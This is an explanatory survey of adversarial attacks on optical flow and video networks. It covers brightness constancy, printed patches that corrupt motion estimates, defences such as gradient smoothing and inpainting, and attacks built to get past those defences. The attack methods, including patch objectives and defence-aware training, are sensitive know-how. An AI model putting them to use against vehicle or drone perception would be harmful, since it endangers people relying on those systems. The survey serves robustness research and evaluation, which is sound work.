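# Adversarial attacks on optical flow and video models

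## How machines estimate motion, and what an attacker gains from time

Optical flow is the apparent motion of each pixel between one frame of a video and the next. To estimate it, a program takes two frames and returns a field of two-dimensional vectors, one for each pixel. A vector might show that a point moved 3 pixels right and 1 up. Engineers use these fields to recognise actions, edit video and navigate robots, and researchers study them for self-driving cars. Other video models track objects, work out where a camera is, or answer questions about a clip. They also compare frames, but do not always compute optical flow.

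An adversarial attack on such a system is a deliberate change to the video, or to the scene in front of the camera, meant to make the system's output wrong. The change is usually small, and a person watching would still see the scene correctly. Research on these attacks began with networks that label single photographs and reached optical flow about five years later, when *Attacking Optical Flow* (Ranjan, Janai and colleagues, 2019) showed that a small printed patch could corrupt motion estimates well outside its edges.

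Optical flow is apparent motion, which can differ from the physical motion of objects. A shadow sliding across a still floor produces flow although nothing solid has moved, and a smooth, evenly coloured ball can spin without producing any. A camera records only brightness and colour, so a program has to infer motion from them.

### From brightness to motion

Write $I(x, y, t)$ for the brightness at pixel $(x, y)$ in frame $t$. Suppose that a point in the scene keeps its brightness while it moves by $u$ pixels across and $v$ pixels down. Then

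$$I(x+u,\; y+v,\; t+1) = I(x, y, t).$$

This assumption is brightness constancy. If the movement is small, a first-order Taylor expansion replaces the left side with $I + I_x u + I_y v + I_t$. Here $I_x$ and $I_y$ are the slopes of brightness across and down the image, and $I_t$ is the change in brightness at a fixed pixel from one frame to the next. The term $I(x, y, t)$ appears on both sides and drops out, which leaves

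$$I_x u + I_y v + I_t = 0.$$

A program can measure all three slopes from the two frames, but that leaves one equation with two unknowns. Horn and Schunck (1981) concluded in *Determining Optical Flow* that a single point is not enough to compute flow. The equation fixes only the part of the motion along the brightness slope, which equals $-I_t / \sqrt{I_x^2 + I_y^2}$, and does not constrain the part at right angles to it.

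This ambiguity is called the aperture problem because it appears when a moving edge is seen through a small hole. A long stripe that slides along its own length looks unchanged through the hole. Repeating patterns are also ambiguous, because a row of identical stripes looks unmoved after it shifts by the width of one stripe plus one gap.

Horn and Schunck's remedy was a second assumption, that neighbouring points move alike. Their method looks for the flow field that minimises

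$$\iint (I_x u + I_y v + I_t)^2 + \alpha^2\left(|\nabla u|^2 + |\nabla v|^2\right) dx\, dy,$$

where the first term punishes violations of brightness constancy, the second punishes abrupt changes in the flow, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. On textured surfaces the first term dominates. In blank areas the second one fills in the motion from the surroundings, which also means that an error at an edge can spread into the blank region beside it.

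The Taylor expansion holds only for small movements. For larger ones, classical programs work from coarse to fine. They shrink both frames, estimate the flow there, and enlarge the result. At a sixteenth of the original width and height, for example, a motion of 16 pixels becomes one pixel. They then warp the second frame, resampling it to undo the motion found so far, and estimate the remaining motion at the next finer size. Small objects that move fast tend to get lost because they vanish from the shrunken frames.

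### Endpoint error, KITTI and Sintel

The usual measure of accuracy is the endpoint error, the distance in pixels between the estimated vector and the true one at the same pixel. Averaged over all $N$ pixels of an image, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sqrt{(u_i - u_i^{*})^2 + (v_i - v_i^{*})^2},$$

with stars marking the true flow. A second measure, Fl-all, gives the percentage of vectors that are badly wrong. It accepts a vector if its error is under 3 pixels or under 5% of the true motion.

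True flow is hard to measure because no sensor records the motion of every pixel. KITTI, a set of real driving scenes, estimates it with a laser scanner that records the scene alongside the camera. The 2012 edition has 194 training pairs of static scenes, with true flow for about half the pixels in each frame and none for distant things such as the sky. The 2015 edition adds moving vehicles, and its makers fitted three-dimensional car models to them. Sintel comes from an open-source animated film, so a computer can calculate the true flow everywhere. It has 1,041 training pairs in two versions, a clean pass and a final pass with motion blur, fog and similar effects.

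Neither set is large enough to train a network from scratch, so Fischer, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2015) made 22,872 artificial pairs for *FlowNet* by pasting rendered chairs onto photographs and moving both at random. Most later networks were trained first on these flying chairs and then on a second artificial set of flying objects, so they learned motion largely from artificial scenes. Reijalt, Gielisse and colleagues (2026), in *On the Real-World Generalisability of Optical Flow Models*, tested how this affects accuracy on real video. Across all the networks they tried, those with lower error on the standard sets also tended to have lower error on real footage. Among the stronger networks, however, real-world accuracy stagnated or got worse as benchmark scores improved.

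### Four families of flow network

Encoder-decoder networks came first. The encoder condenses the frames into a coarse grid of features (lists of numbers that describe what is at each place), and the decoder expands these into a flow field. Fischer and colleagues built one version that stacks the two frames and another, FlowNetC, that processes them separately and then compares them in a correlation layer. This layer, which has no trainable weights, compares the feature vector at each place in the first frame with the vectors at nearby places in the second. It multiplies each pair of vectors entry by entry and adds the products to get a score. A high score suggests a match. Each feature depends on an area of the input image, its receptive field, so a disturbance in one spot can alter features some distance away. Ilg, Mayer and colleagues (2016), in *FlowNet 2.0*, stacked several such networks,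 warped the second frame between them and added a subnetwork for small motions. FlowNet2 cut the original's error by more than half.

Pyramid networks bring back the coarse-to-fine scheme. *Optical Flow Estimation using a Spatial Pyramid Network* (Ranjan and Black, 2016) introduced SpyNet, in which a separate small network at each image size outputs only a correction to the flow from the next smaller size. SpyNet has 1.2 million parameters, compared with 39 million for FlowNetC. *PWC-Net* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to learned features, because raw pixel values change with shadows and lighting. At each level, it warps the features of the second frame and then searches for matches within only 4 pixels.

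Recurrent models follow the design of *RAFT* (Teed and Deng, 2020), which computes a match score between every place in the first frame and every place in the second, at an eighth of the original resolution. A small update unit starts from zero motion everywhere, then repeatedly looks up the scores around each pixel's current best guess and outputs a correction. On KITTI, the endpoint error fell from 15.3 pixels after one update to 6.0 after eight and 5.0 after 32. GMA (Jiang, Campbell and colleagues, 2021, *Learning to Estimate Hidden Motions with Global Motion Aggregation*) deals with points that have no match because they leave the frame or pass behind something. It finds pixels of similar appearance elsewhere in the first frame, which probably belong to the same object, and uses their motion to estimate the motion of the unmatched points. In principle, this can also spread a wrong motion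 estimate to other pixels.

Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, relate distant parts of an input to one another directly. *FlowFormer* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) keeps RAFT's table of match scores but compresses each pixel's scores into a few short vectors. A transformer then exchanges information among the vectors of each pixel and across pixels, and a recurrent decoder estimates the flow from the result. This reduced the error on Sintel's final pass to 2.09 pixels, from 2.47 for GMA and 2.86 for RAFT. The newest design, WAFT, uses high-resolution warping instead of the table of scores, according to *Optical Flow from Photons* (2026).

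These networks assume that matching places in the two frames should look the same, a premise Huang and colleagues state outright. This is a looser form of the assumption behind the brightness constancy equation, which none of the networks solves.

### The choices that define an attack

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can calculate how the output depends on each pixel. The attacker changes the pixels slightly in the direction that makes the output worse, then repeats the process. Training works in much the same way, except that it adjusts the weights rather than the pixels, and does so to reduce the error. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights and often builds the perturbation on another network in the hope that it will transfer, meaning that it will also work on the target network. Black-box access is the realistic assumption for a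 commercial car.

A global perturbation changes every pixel slightly, within a set limit. The limit may apply to the largest change at any pixel or to a kind of average over the frame, and a typical limit on the average is 1% of the colour range. A patch replaces a small region of the frame, limited in area, with a pattern the attacker designs. Anyone can see the patch, but few people would know what it is for.

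Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any large error, while a targeted attack pushes the output toward a result chosen in advance. For optical flow, that result is a whole motion field, called the target flow, such as one with no motion anywhere or with every vector reversed. The global attack in *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow* (Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn, 2022) is targeted.

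A frame-specific perturbation is made for one pair of frames and is usually useless on the next. A universal perturbation works on many inputs but has a weaker effect on each. Only a universal perturbation can be prepared before the attacker knows what the camera will see. For video, Schmalfuss and colleagues also distinguish joint perturbations, which are identical in both frames, from disjoint ones, which differ from frame to frame.

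Finally, an attack is digital if it edits the image data and physical if it alters what reaches the lens. Researchers had tried printed pictures, patterned spectacles, stickers on stop signs and 3D-printed objects against classifiers before anyone attacked optical flow. Physical attacks on flow then used printed patches, and *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (2026) uses infrared light. Physical attacks are much harder to carry out, but they are also much more worrying, because a digital attacker needs access to the data stream, and someone with that access to a car or drone can often do worse things than disturb its optical flow.

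### A worked example: false motion from a change in brightness

The following illustration uses a single row of pixels, so that the equation shrinks to $I_x u + I_t = 0$. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and rises by 0.05 with each pixel to the right. Nothing in the scene moves. Now the attacker brightens the second frame, and only the second, by 0.02. That is about 5 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, hard to notice in a single picture. The equation gives

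$$u = -\frac{I_t}{I_x} = -\frac{0.02}{0.05} = -0.4,$$

a false motion of 0.4 pixels to the left. The result makes geometric sense: raising a ramp by a small amount looks exactly like sliding it sideways.

With a gentler slope of 0.01 per pixel, the same brightening produces a false motion of 2 pixels. Low-contrast surfaces, such as a plain wall or a road under an overcast sky, are therefore the easiest to disturb under this equation. A smoothness term reduces the effect because it limits the influence of weak slopes.

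If the attacker brightens both frames by 0.02, then $I_t$ is zero, the slope is unchanged, and the false motion disappears, because the equation responds to the difference between the frames. An image classifier processes one frame at a time, so two frames of a still scene, one slightly lighter, can each appear normal when classified separately even though the difference between them produces false motion.

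Uniform brightening is a poor way to fake motion, though. Where brightness falls toward the right, it pushes the estimate to the right instead of the left, and on a textured surface the two errors largely cancel when averaged. To fake a uniform motion $u$, the attacker has to add $-u I_x$ at each pixel, which darkens the rising slopes and brightens the falling ones. To first order, this shifts the original picture by $u$ pixels, so the natural way to fool the bare equation is to imitate real motion.

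Networks compare learned features, and training gives them some tolerance to changes in brightness. When Teed and Deng trained RAFT, they recoloured the two frames of a pair independently 20% of the time, so the training data included many pairs in which brightness constancy fails. Reijalt and colleagues measured how much sensitivity remains in networks trained only on artificial scenes. They selected 250 pairs of frames in which nothing moved and only the lighting, shadows or glare changed. The true flow is zero at every pixel, so they counted any estimated motion of 3 pixels or more as an error. The table lists these error rates beside the same trained networks' error on Sintel.

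| Network | Family | Endpoint error, Sintel final pass (pixels) | Still pixels with false motion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | encoder-decoder | 4.61 | 21.5 |
| FlowNet2 | encoder-decoder | 3.64 | 7.0 |
| PWC-Net | pyramid | 4.06 | 18.2 |
| RAFT | recurrent | 2.69 | 6.9 |
| GMA | recurrent | 2.75 | 7.4 |
| SEA-RAFT (small) | recurrent | 3.73 | 22.2 |
| FlowFormer | transformer | 2.34 | 11.0 |
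| WAFT | warping only | 2.17 | 1.0 |

Nobody designed these lighting changes to do harm, and many were far stronger than 0.02, so the rates are weak evidence of what a deliberate attack would achieve. They do show that a change of light alone can produce false motion in modern networks, and that a network's accuracy is a poor predictor of how susceptible it is. FlowFormer is more accurate than RAFT on Sintel but does worse here, and SEA-RAFT, a 2024 descendant of RAFT, does no better here than FlowNetC from 2015.

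### What time adds for the attacker

An attacker gains most directly by hiding the attack in the differences between frames. A defence that inspects each frame separately for odd textures or unnatural noise will miss the attack if every frame looks plausible. It would have to examine the changes between frames, where real motion, passing shadows and the camera's exposure control already cause large variations.

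An attacker can change the order or timing of frames without altering any pixels. Playing a clip backwards leaves each frame's label unchanged but turns an opening door into a closing one. If an object moves 5 pixels per frame, dropping one frame makes the next motion estimate 10 pixels, and repeating a frame makes it zero. A program that converts pixels per frame into speed by assuming that frames arrive at even intervals will get the speed wrong in both cases.

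Many video systems also have a memory, which can carry an error forward. RAFT can optionally start from the flow of the previous pair of frames instead of from zero motion, which lowered its error on Sintel's final pass from 3.18 to 2.86 pixels. However, a corrupted estimate then becomes the starting point for the next. RAFT may well recover within a few updates, because Teed and Deng trained its update unit to settle on a stable answer. Systems that add up motion can't recover this way. Visual odometry works out a camera's path by chaining together its movements from frame to frame, and SLAM also builds a map. In pure odometry, a single false turn of half a degree puts the estimated position almost 90 centimetres off to the side after another 100 metres, even if every later measurement is perfect. SLAM can correct this when the camera returns to a place it has already mapped.

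Then there is the output. A classifier chooses from a finite list, so an attack on it has a natural finishing line, the point at which the label flips. In the standard formulation the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that gets there. A flow field has no label to flip. Every vector can be off by any amount, and it is unclear in advance whether a network can produce a given target flow at all. Schmalfuss and colleagues therefore turn the problem around: fix the size of the perturbation and bring the output as close to the target as possible,

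$$\min_{\delta_1,\, \delta_2}\; \text{distance}\big(f_{\text{attacked}},\, f_{\text{target}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert(\delta_1, \delta_2)\rVert \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the changes to the two frames and $\varepsilon$ is the limit. They measure a network's robustness by the average endpoint error between its flow before and after an attack of that size. A lower score means a more robust network. The true flow plays no part in this, so a network that always output zero would get a perfect score, and the figure means something only alongside an accuracy figure.

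A continuous output lets an attacker make finer changes than a wrong label does. The attacker can shrink the vectors on a single pedestrian without changing the rest of the street, or add a bias too small to look like a fault. It also makes it harder for the defender to tell whether an attack has succeeded. The 2-pixel error in the worked example would count as correct under KITTI's 3-pixel rule, but with that error, a drone that holds its position by cancelling the motion its camera detects would drift by 2 pixels' worth every frame.

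### What time costs the attacker

An attack that changes from frame to frame must be timed to the frames. Someone editing the video file can do this easily, but someone using a lamp must synchronize it with a camera shutter they don't control. At 30 frames per second, a new exposure begins every 33 milliseconds. Suppose the lamp in the worked example comes on halfway through the first exposure and stays on. The first frame then brightens by 0.01 and the second by 0.02, so the difference between them is 0.01 and the false motion is 0.2 pixels instead of 0.4. The other half of the jump falls between the first frame and the one before it. A printed pattern avoids this problem because it doesn't have to be timed to the exposures.

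Printed patterns must move as real objects do. A car that travels at 72 kilometres an hour and films 20 frames per second moves 1 metre between frames. In that time, a sign 20 metres ahead grows by about 5% in the image. If the sign is 100 pixels from the point the car is heading for, it also shifts about 5 pixels outward. The attacker can't control this motion, so the pattern has to work at every size and angle along the way. Ranjan and colleagues designed their patches to stay at the same place in both frames, as a sticker on the windscreen would. For a more realistic test, they placed the patch in the three-dimensional scene and used KITTI's record of the camera's movement to calculate where it should appear in the second frame.

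Averaging over frames also works against the attacker. Suppose the second frame is brighter by 0.02 and the third returns to normal. The first pair of frames yields a false motion of 0.4 pixels to the left and the second pair yields 0.4 pixels to the right, so they cancel. An attacker who wants a steady false motion from brightening must add another 0.02 with every frame, and the picture is fully white after at most 50 frames, which is less than two seconds of video. A display that scrolls a repeating pattern has no such limit, and averaging does not help against a printed patch that biases every estimate in the same direction.

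Averaging over frames delays the defender's response. A car that collects ten frames at 30 frames per second before acting reacts a third of a second late. If it is moving at 72 kilometres an hour, it travels almost 7 metres in that time.

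## A printed patch that corrupts motion estimates far beyond its edges

Ranjan and colleagues adapted the adversarial patch, which Brown and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2017, to optical flow. Here the patch has to disturb flow vectors across the image, including outside the area it covers.

### Training a patch to reverse the flow

Let $(u, v)$ be the flow that a network computes from two clean frames. The attacker rotates and scales a patch $p$, pastes it at the same location in both frames and runs the network again, which gives a second flow $(\tilde u, \tilde v)$. Ranjan and colleagues look for the patch

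$$\hat p = \arg\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(u,v)\cdot(\tilde u,\tilde v)}{\lVert(u,v)\rVert\,\lVert(\tilde u,\tilde v)\rVert}\right].$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two flows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if the patch has reversed the motion, so minimising it pushes the network toward reversed flow. The lengths of the vectors don't affect it. If the original vector is (4, 0), then (−4, 0) and (−40, 0) both score −1, although they are 8 and 44 pixels from the original. The very large errors that some patches cause are therefore a by-product of this objective.

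The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over frame pairs, positions in the image, rotations of up to 10 degrees and size changes of up to 5%. Each training step draws a new combination of these, which favours patterns that work across all of them. An attacker can print the resulting universal perturbation in advance.

The objective compares the attacked flow with the network's own output on clean frames, not with the true flow. This let Ranjan and colleagues train on about 32,000 unlabelled frames, whereas KITTI's 2015 training set has true flow for only 200 pairs. An attacker therefore needs only ordinary video. However, where the network was already wrong, reversing its output may not increase the error.

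### Which networks failed

Ranjan and colleagues attacked five networks: FlowNetC, FlowNet2, SpyNet, PWC-Net and Back2Future, a pyramid network that learns without labelled flow. For each network, they trained circular patches of four sizes, pasted them at random places in the KITTI 2015 training images and measured the endpoint error against the true flow. None of the networks had been fine-tuned on KITTI, so their errors are large even without an attack.

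| Network | No attack | Patch 0.1% of image | 0.5% | 2.1% | 4.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 14.56 | 29.07 | 40.27 | 82.41 | 95.32 |
| FlowNet2 | 11.90 | 17.04 | 24.42 | 38.57 | 59.58 |
| SpyNet | 20.26 | 20.59 | 21.00 | 21.22 | 21.00 |
| PWC-Net | 11.03 | 11.37 | 11.50 | 11.86 | 12.52 |
| Back2Future | 17.49 | 18.04 | 18.24 | 18.73 | 18.43 |

The two encoder-decoder networks, FlowNetC and FlowNet2, failed badly. A 25-pixel-wide patch in a 1,280-pixel-wide image doubled FlowNetC's error. Patches covering about 0.5% of the image could disturb the motion estimates across up to half of it, and they did the most damage near the centre. In many scenes, the motion of whole objects vanished from the output.

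The attack barely affects the three pyramid networks, and in PWC-Net and Back2Future the errors caused by the smallest patch stay within the patch itself. But SpyNet, though stable, is less accurate without any attack than FlowNet2 is when attacked with the smallest patch.

### Unknown networks, moving patches and a real print

For a black-box test, Ranjan and colleagues trained one patch on both FlowNet2 and PWC-Net, then tested it on all five networks and two classical methods, LDOF and EpicFlow. FlowNetC's error rose from 14.56 to 86.12 pixels, although the patch was not trained on it, and FlowNet2's rose from 11.90 to 36.13. No other error rose by more than about 3%, and PWC-Net's did not rise at all, even though the patch was trained on it.

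This is weak evidence that black-box attacks work in general. FlowNet2 contains a FlowNetC, so the only unfamiliar network that the patch defeated had a design that the patch had, in effect, already been optimized against.

The same test also showed whether a patch trained while fixed in the image would still work on a wall or a road sign that the car drives past. The patch moved with the scene, at a random depth in the free space in front of the camera. Where KITTI had no record of the camera's motion, Ranjan and colleagues left the patch still. The moving patch raised FlowNetC's error to 86.12 pixels, slightly more than the 77.78 pixels for a fixed one. Leaving the patch's own pixels out of the calculation lowered the moving patch's figure only to 80.69, so nearly all of the damage lay outside the patch.

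Ranjan and colleagues then printed the patch at eight times its size in the image and filmed it in a real scene. The print disrupted FlowNetC equally well whether the camera was still or moving, but disrupted FlowNet2 more when the camera moved. The effect disappeared when a person stood in front of the print. They published the code and a video but no error figures for the printed version, so the test shows that the attack can survive printing, but not how often it does.

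There are reasons to expect some loss. The training varied rotation and size but not lighting or colour, and *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* notes that printers can't reproduce every colour and that cameras add noise. Ranjan and colleagues also found it impractical to train for larger changes of size and angle. *Across Viewpoints and Time* (2026) takes up that problem for other video models, with a single printable texture that has to work across many videos and camera paths. Because a change to the texture that helps on one path can hurt on another, the method first trains it to produce similar internal features in all of them, and only then to cause errors. The texture disrupted models that interpret or anticipate events in video, even after printing and refilming, but none of these models were flow networks.

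### The zero-flow test

To find out why the patch works, Ranjan and colleagues filled an image with random noise, pasted the patch on it and gave the network that same image as both frames. Since nothing moves, the flow should be zero at every pixel. They then compared the network's activations with and without the patch, layer by layer.

In FlowNetC, the patch's influence spreads through the encoder until it covers the whole image. The decoder's deconvolution layers, which enlarge the coarse features, narrow the spread somewhat but strongly amplify the activations. The layers that output flow combine this spread with the amplified activations, producing a large error over a wide area. PWC-Net also outputs large false motion at its coarsest levels, with or without the patch, but its finer levels mostly correct it.

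Ranjan and colleagues drew three conclusions:

- The networks treat different parts of the image differently even when nothing moves.
- Pyramid networks make large errors at coarse resolutions but can recover from them.
- Deconvolution layers amplify activations and add a checkerboard pattern of their own.

They suggested that building classical ideas such as pyramids and correlations into networks makes them more robust.

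This diagnosis is incomplete, because PWC-Net shares the first and third faults but resists the patch, so neither fault is sufficient to make a network vulnerable. Correlation doesn't explain the resistance either, since FlowNetC has a correlation layer and is the most vulnerable of the five networks. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, Schrodi, Saikia and Brox later traced the weakness to the aperture problem combined with poor choices in architectural details.

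### Finding the patch and removing it

One defence is to find the patch and erase it before the frames reach the network. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (LGS; Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) proposed a way to do this for image classifiers. Adversarial patches tend to be full of abrupt colour changes, so LGS detects places where brightness changes sharply from pixel to pixel.

It works in three steps. LGS first computes the gradient at each pixel and rescales the values so that the strongest in the image is 1 and the weakest 0. It then divides the image into overlapping blocks and marks those whose gradients exceed a threshold. Finally it darkens the marked pixels in proportion to their gradient,

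$$I_{\text{LGS}} = \big(1 - \text{clip}(b\,\bar G M)\big)\, I,$$

where $\bar G$ is the rescaled gradient, $M$ is 1 in marked blocks and 0 elsewhere, $b$ sets the strength, and the clip keeps the product between 0 and 1. On photographs, a patch covering 4% of the image cut a classifier's accuracy from 75.6% to 0.8%. LGS brought it back to 69.4%, at a cost of about 4.6 percentage points on clean images.

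Anand and colleagues applied LGS to flow-based action recognition in 2020 and proposed an alternative, inpainting with Laplacian prior (ILP). ILP uses second derivatives, which measure how quickly the gradient changes. It rechecks each pixel in a marked block to unmark those marked by mistake, and fills the rest with surrounding colours instead of blackening them.

Both methods seemed to work, but Anand and colleagues had tested them only on patches designed without knowledge of the defence, and had measured the accuracy of action recognition rather than of the flow. *Detection Defenses* (Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2024) tested the methods on patches designed to counter them and measured the accuracy of the flow.

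### Attacks that take the defence into account

An attacker who knows about LGS wants to calculate how each pixel of the patch affects the final flow when the defence is applied. But marking a block is a yes-or-no decision, and a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't alter it, so the calculation returns nothing useful. Scheurer and colleagues got around this with a known trick. They ran the real defence forwards but replaced the yes-or-no steps with a simple pass-through when calculating backwards. They also penalised the patch's own gradients, using first derivatives for LGS and second derivatives for ILP, to favour smooth patches that the defence would not detect.

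They trained patches 100 pixels wide for seven networks. The table gives the KITTI results for six of them; the seventh, a modified FlowNetC, followed the same pattern as PWC-Net. The first three columns of figures are endpoint errors without an attack. The last three are robustness scores, here the average change in flow outside the patch. They attacked the undefended networks with a standard patch and the defended ones with a patch made to account for their defence.

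| Network | Error, no defence | Error, LGS | Error, ILP | Robustness, no defence | Robustness, LGS | Robustness, ILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 15.42 | 16.70 | 16.46 | 73.74 | 23.36 | 55.26 |
| SpyNet | 24.03 | 25.15 | 24.74 | 1.48 | 4.05 | 3.36 |
| PWC-Net | 13.26 | 14.61 | 14.52 | 2.17 | 4.13 | 4.25 |
| RAFT | 0.63 | 1.42 | 1.36 | 0.33 | 1.46 | 1.49 |
| GMA | 0.61 | 1.55 | 1.39 | 0.56 | 1.60 | 1.51 |
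| FlowFormer | 0.62 | 1.42 | 1.30 | 0.57 | 1.67 | 1.81 |

RAFT trained only on artificial scenes has an error of about 5 pixels on KITTI, so this version, with an error of 0.63 pixels, was probably trained on KITTI itself.

Both defences make every network less accurate on clean frames. The accurate networks are affected most, with the errors of RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer roughly doubling. Only FlowNetC becomes more robust. LGS cut its score from 73.74 to 3.75 against a standard patch, but an attack designed for LGS raised it to 23.36. ILP cut the score to 4.66, but an attack designed for ILP raised it to 55.26, so an attacker who knows that ILP is in use can recover most of the original effect.

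The other networks' worse scores are harder to interpret. Scheurer and colleagues had expected smooth patches, but the strongest ones against defended RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer were full of fine noise, which should be easy to detect. They suspected that the patches were exploiting the defence rather than the network. To check, they pasted in a plain checkerboard with no training. It changed undefended RAFT's flow by only 0.19 pixels, but by 1.45 with LGS and 1.53 with ILP.

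This happens because the defences also damage clean frames. A street scene has many sharp edges, so LGS blackens parts of cars, signs and trees. When the frame contains a noisy patch, LGS mostly blackens the patch instead, probably because the rescaling makes every other edge look weak by comparison. The rest of the picture then survives, and the flow changes a great deal because it becomes more accurate. The appendix to *Detection Defenses* supports this explanation. With ILP, RAFT's error against the true flow was 1.36 pixels on clean frames and 0.68 under the attack designed for ILP. Undefended RAFT under a standard patch had an error of 0.80.

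The claim that the defences harm robustness is true of the score, which counts any change as damage, but it misrepresents the danger. The stronger objection to ILP and LGS is that they degrade ordinary frames, which are almost all the frames a car will see. The 0.68 does not prove that ILP is safe under attack, because Scheurer and colleagues selected their patches by the robustness score. A patch selected to maximise the true error might do more harm.

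Their settings may also have exaggerated the damage done by the defences. They tuned both defences on FlowNetC and used the same settings for every network. For LGS, they set the strength to $b = 15$, where Naseer and colleagues had used 2.3. At 15, any pixel in a marked block turns black once its rescaled gradient reaches one fifteenth of the maximum. A weaker setting might have done RAFT less damage, though it would presumably have stopped fewer patches.

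Results on other data are mixed. On HD1K, a set of real driving scenes, and Spring, a detailed animated film, the defences again worsened accuracy and robustness for every network outside the FlowNetC family. On Sintel they sometimes helped. On its final pass, a standard patch changed GMA's flow by 4.72 pixels without a defence and by 0.34 with LGS. Older rendered films have fewer sharp edges that the defence can wrongly treat as a patch.

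### Other defences, and what 2025 and 2026 added

A defender can look for the patch in the network's activations instead of in the image. In *Spatially Constrained Adversarial Attack Detection and Localization in the Representation Space*, Kim, Cintas and colleagues recorded a network's activations on 100 clean frame pairs. For a new pair, their method ranks each activation against those records and searches for a compact region where unusually many are high. It needs no examples of attacks and does not alter the frames.

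On RAFT, the detector perfectly separated clean image pairs from pairs with a patch covering 4.8% of the image. With patches covering 0.5%, it scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For PWC-Net on KITTI, it scored only 0.58 even with the large patches. In Kim and colleagues' own tests, the small patch raised RAFT's error on KITTI from 5.86 to 7.37 pixels, about half the increase that the large one caused. This casts doubt on their argument that small patches matter little because they barely affect the flow. The method doesn't repair the flow, and Kim and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who tries to keep the activations looking normal.

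Another approach checks whether warping one frame with the estimated flow reproduces the neighbouring frame, as it should if the flow is right. Under attack, the reconstruction is distorted. *Adversarially Robust Video Perception by Seeing Motion* describes a defence for action recognition that adjusts the video until the reconstruction matches the neighbouring frame. It targets faint noise rather than patches.

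The same is true of the most relevant recent defence, *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It shifts the input by a few pixels in every direction, computes the features of each shifted copy, shifts the features back and averages them. If the attack's effects on the copies are unrelated, averaging $N$ copies shrinks them by a factor of about $\sqrt{N}$. Shifts of up to one pixel each way give nine copies, which reduces the effects to about a third. The method needs no retraining and avoids the main fault of LGS because it doesn't blacken anything.

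For optical flow, it recovered at most 29.2% of the accuracy lost to an attack, compared with 71.9% for stereo matching, which estimates depth from two cameras. It also seems unlikely to stop a patch, because the $\sqrt{N}$ argument depends on small shifts scrambling the perturbation's effect, but Ranjan and colleagues trained their patches to work at any position.

Classifiers have a stronger protection, a proof that no patch up to a given size can change the answer. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) explains that PatchCleanser covers parts of the image with masks in two rounds and compares the resulting labels. Some mask will hide the patch, so disagreement between labels reveals an attack. For patches covering 2% of the image, PatchCleanser guarantees the correct label on 62.1% of ImageNet photographs. *CertMask* (2025) reports better accuracy with computation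 that grows only linearly, but leaves video models to future work.

Applying the idea to flow would not be simple. Two flow fields always differ a little, unlike labels, which can match exactly, so a defender would have to decide how much disagreement counts as an attack. A mask also hides the motion underneath it, so if it covers a pedestrian, the network has to estimate the pedestrian's motion without those pixels.

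## Why repeating patterns fool flow networks, and how one network was repaired

Masks and filters are meant to keep a patch from reaching the network. Schrodi and colleagues instead looked for the fault inside the network that lets a small patch do so much damage. Ranjan and colleagues had suspected the encoder-decoder design, because FlowNetC and FlowNet2 failed while the three pyramid networks held up. However, they had not attacked FlowNetS, the version of the original FlowNet that stacks the two frames, on its own. Like FlowNetC, it is an encoder-decoder without a pyramid, but it has no correlation layer.

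A trained patch 153 pixels wide raised FlowNetC's endpoint error from 11.50 to 51.99 pixels. A patch trained against FlowNetS raised that network's error only from 14.33 to 17.92. An encoder-decoder can therefore resist the attack, so this design alone can't cause the vulnerability, although the decoder may amplify the damage. Schrodi and colleagues compare a pyramid to a dam, which can prevent a flood although rain causes it. In the appendix to *Attacking Optical Flow*, Ranjan and colleagues had already noticed that the FlowNetS parts of FlowNet2 seemed less vulnerable than its FlowNetC part.

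These errors are for the worst placement of the patch in each image. Schrodi and colleagues moved the patch across the image in steps of 25 pixels and recorded the error at each position. For a patch 102 pixels wide, this gives more than 500 positions. The patch stays in the same place in both frames, so they counted the true motion beneath it as zero.

### Swapping features to locate the fault

Schrodi and colleagues first compared FlowNetC's features with and without the patch. They used the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two sets of feature vectors are. The discrepancy was 0.246 just before the correlation layer and 3.331 just after. In PWC-Net and RAFT, it hardly changed across their correlation layers.

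A jump like this shows where the features diverge, but not whether the divergence causes the error. To test that, Schrodi and colleagues replaced features while the network was running:

1. They pasted a patch of random noise into the frames, ran FlowNetC and saved its features.
2. They put a trained patch of the same size in the same place and ran the network again.
3. Partway through, they overwrote the features of one component with the saved ones.
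4. They let the network finish and measured the error.

The noise patch hides the same pixels as the trained patch, so any difference between the runs comes from the pattern.

With the patch present and no features replaced, the error was 25.95 pixels. Replacing the correlation features with clean ones cut it to 12.67, close to FlowNetC's 11.50 without a patch. Clean encoder features cut it to 11.31, as expected, because the correlations are calculated from them. FlowNetC also has a bypass, a small convolution that carries encoder features around the correlation layer. Using clean features in the bypass did not help, and the error was 28.36.

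The next layer receives only the correlations and the bypass features, so the bypass run shows that corrupted correlations were enough to sustain the full error. Cleaning the correlations removed about nine-tenths of the added error. This evidence is stronger than the 2019 pictures of activations because it comes from an intervention, but it doesn't explain why the patch corrupts the correlations.

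### Too many matches

The trained patches contain repeating motifs, which can give a point many equally good matches. For example, if vertical black and white stripes repeat every 8 pixels and the correlation layer searches 40 pixels in each direction, a point on the stripes in the first frame looks the same as the points 8, 16, 24, 32 and 40 pixels to its left and right in the second. Including the correct one, that makes 11 matches in a horizontal row. The stripes also look the same when shifted up or down, so each of the 11 becomes a whole column of matches.

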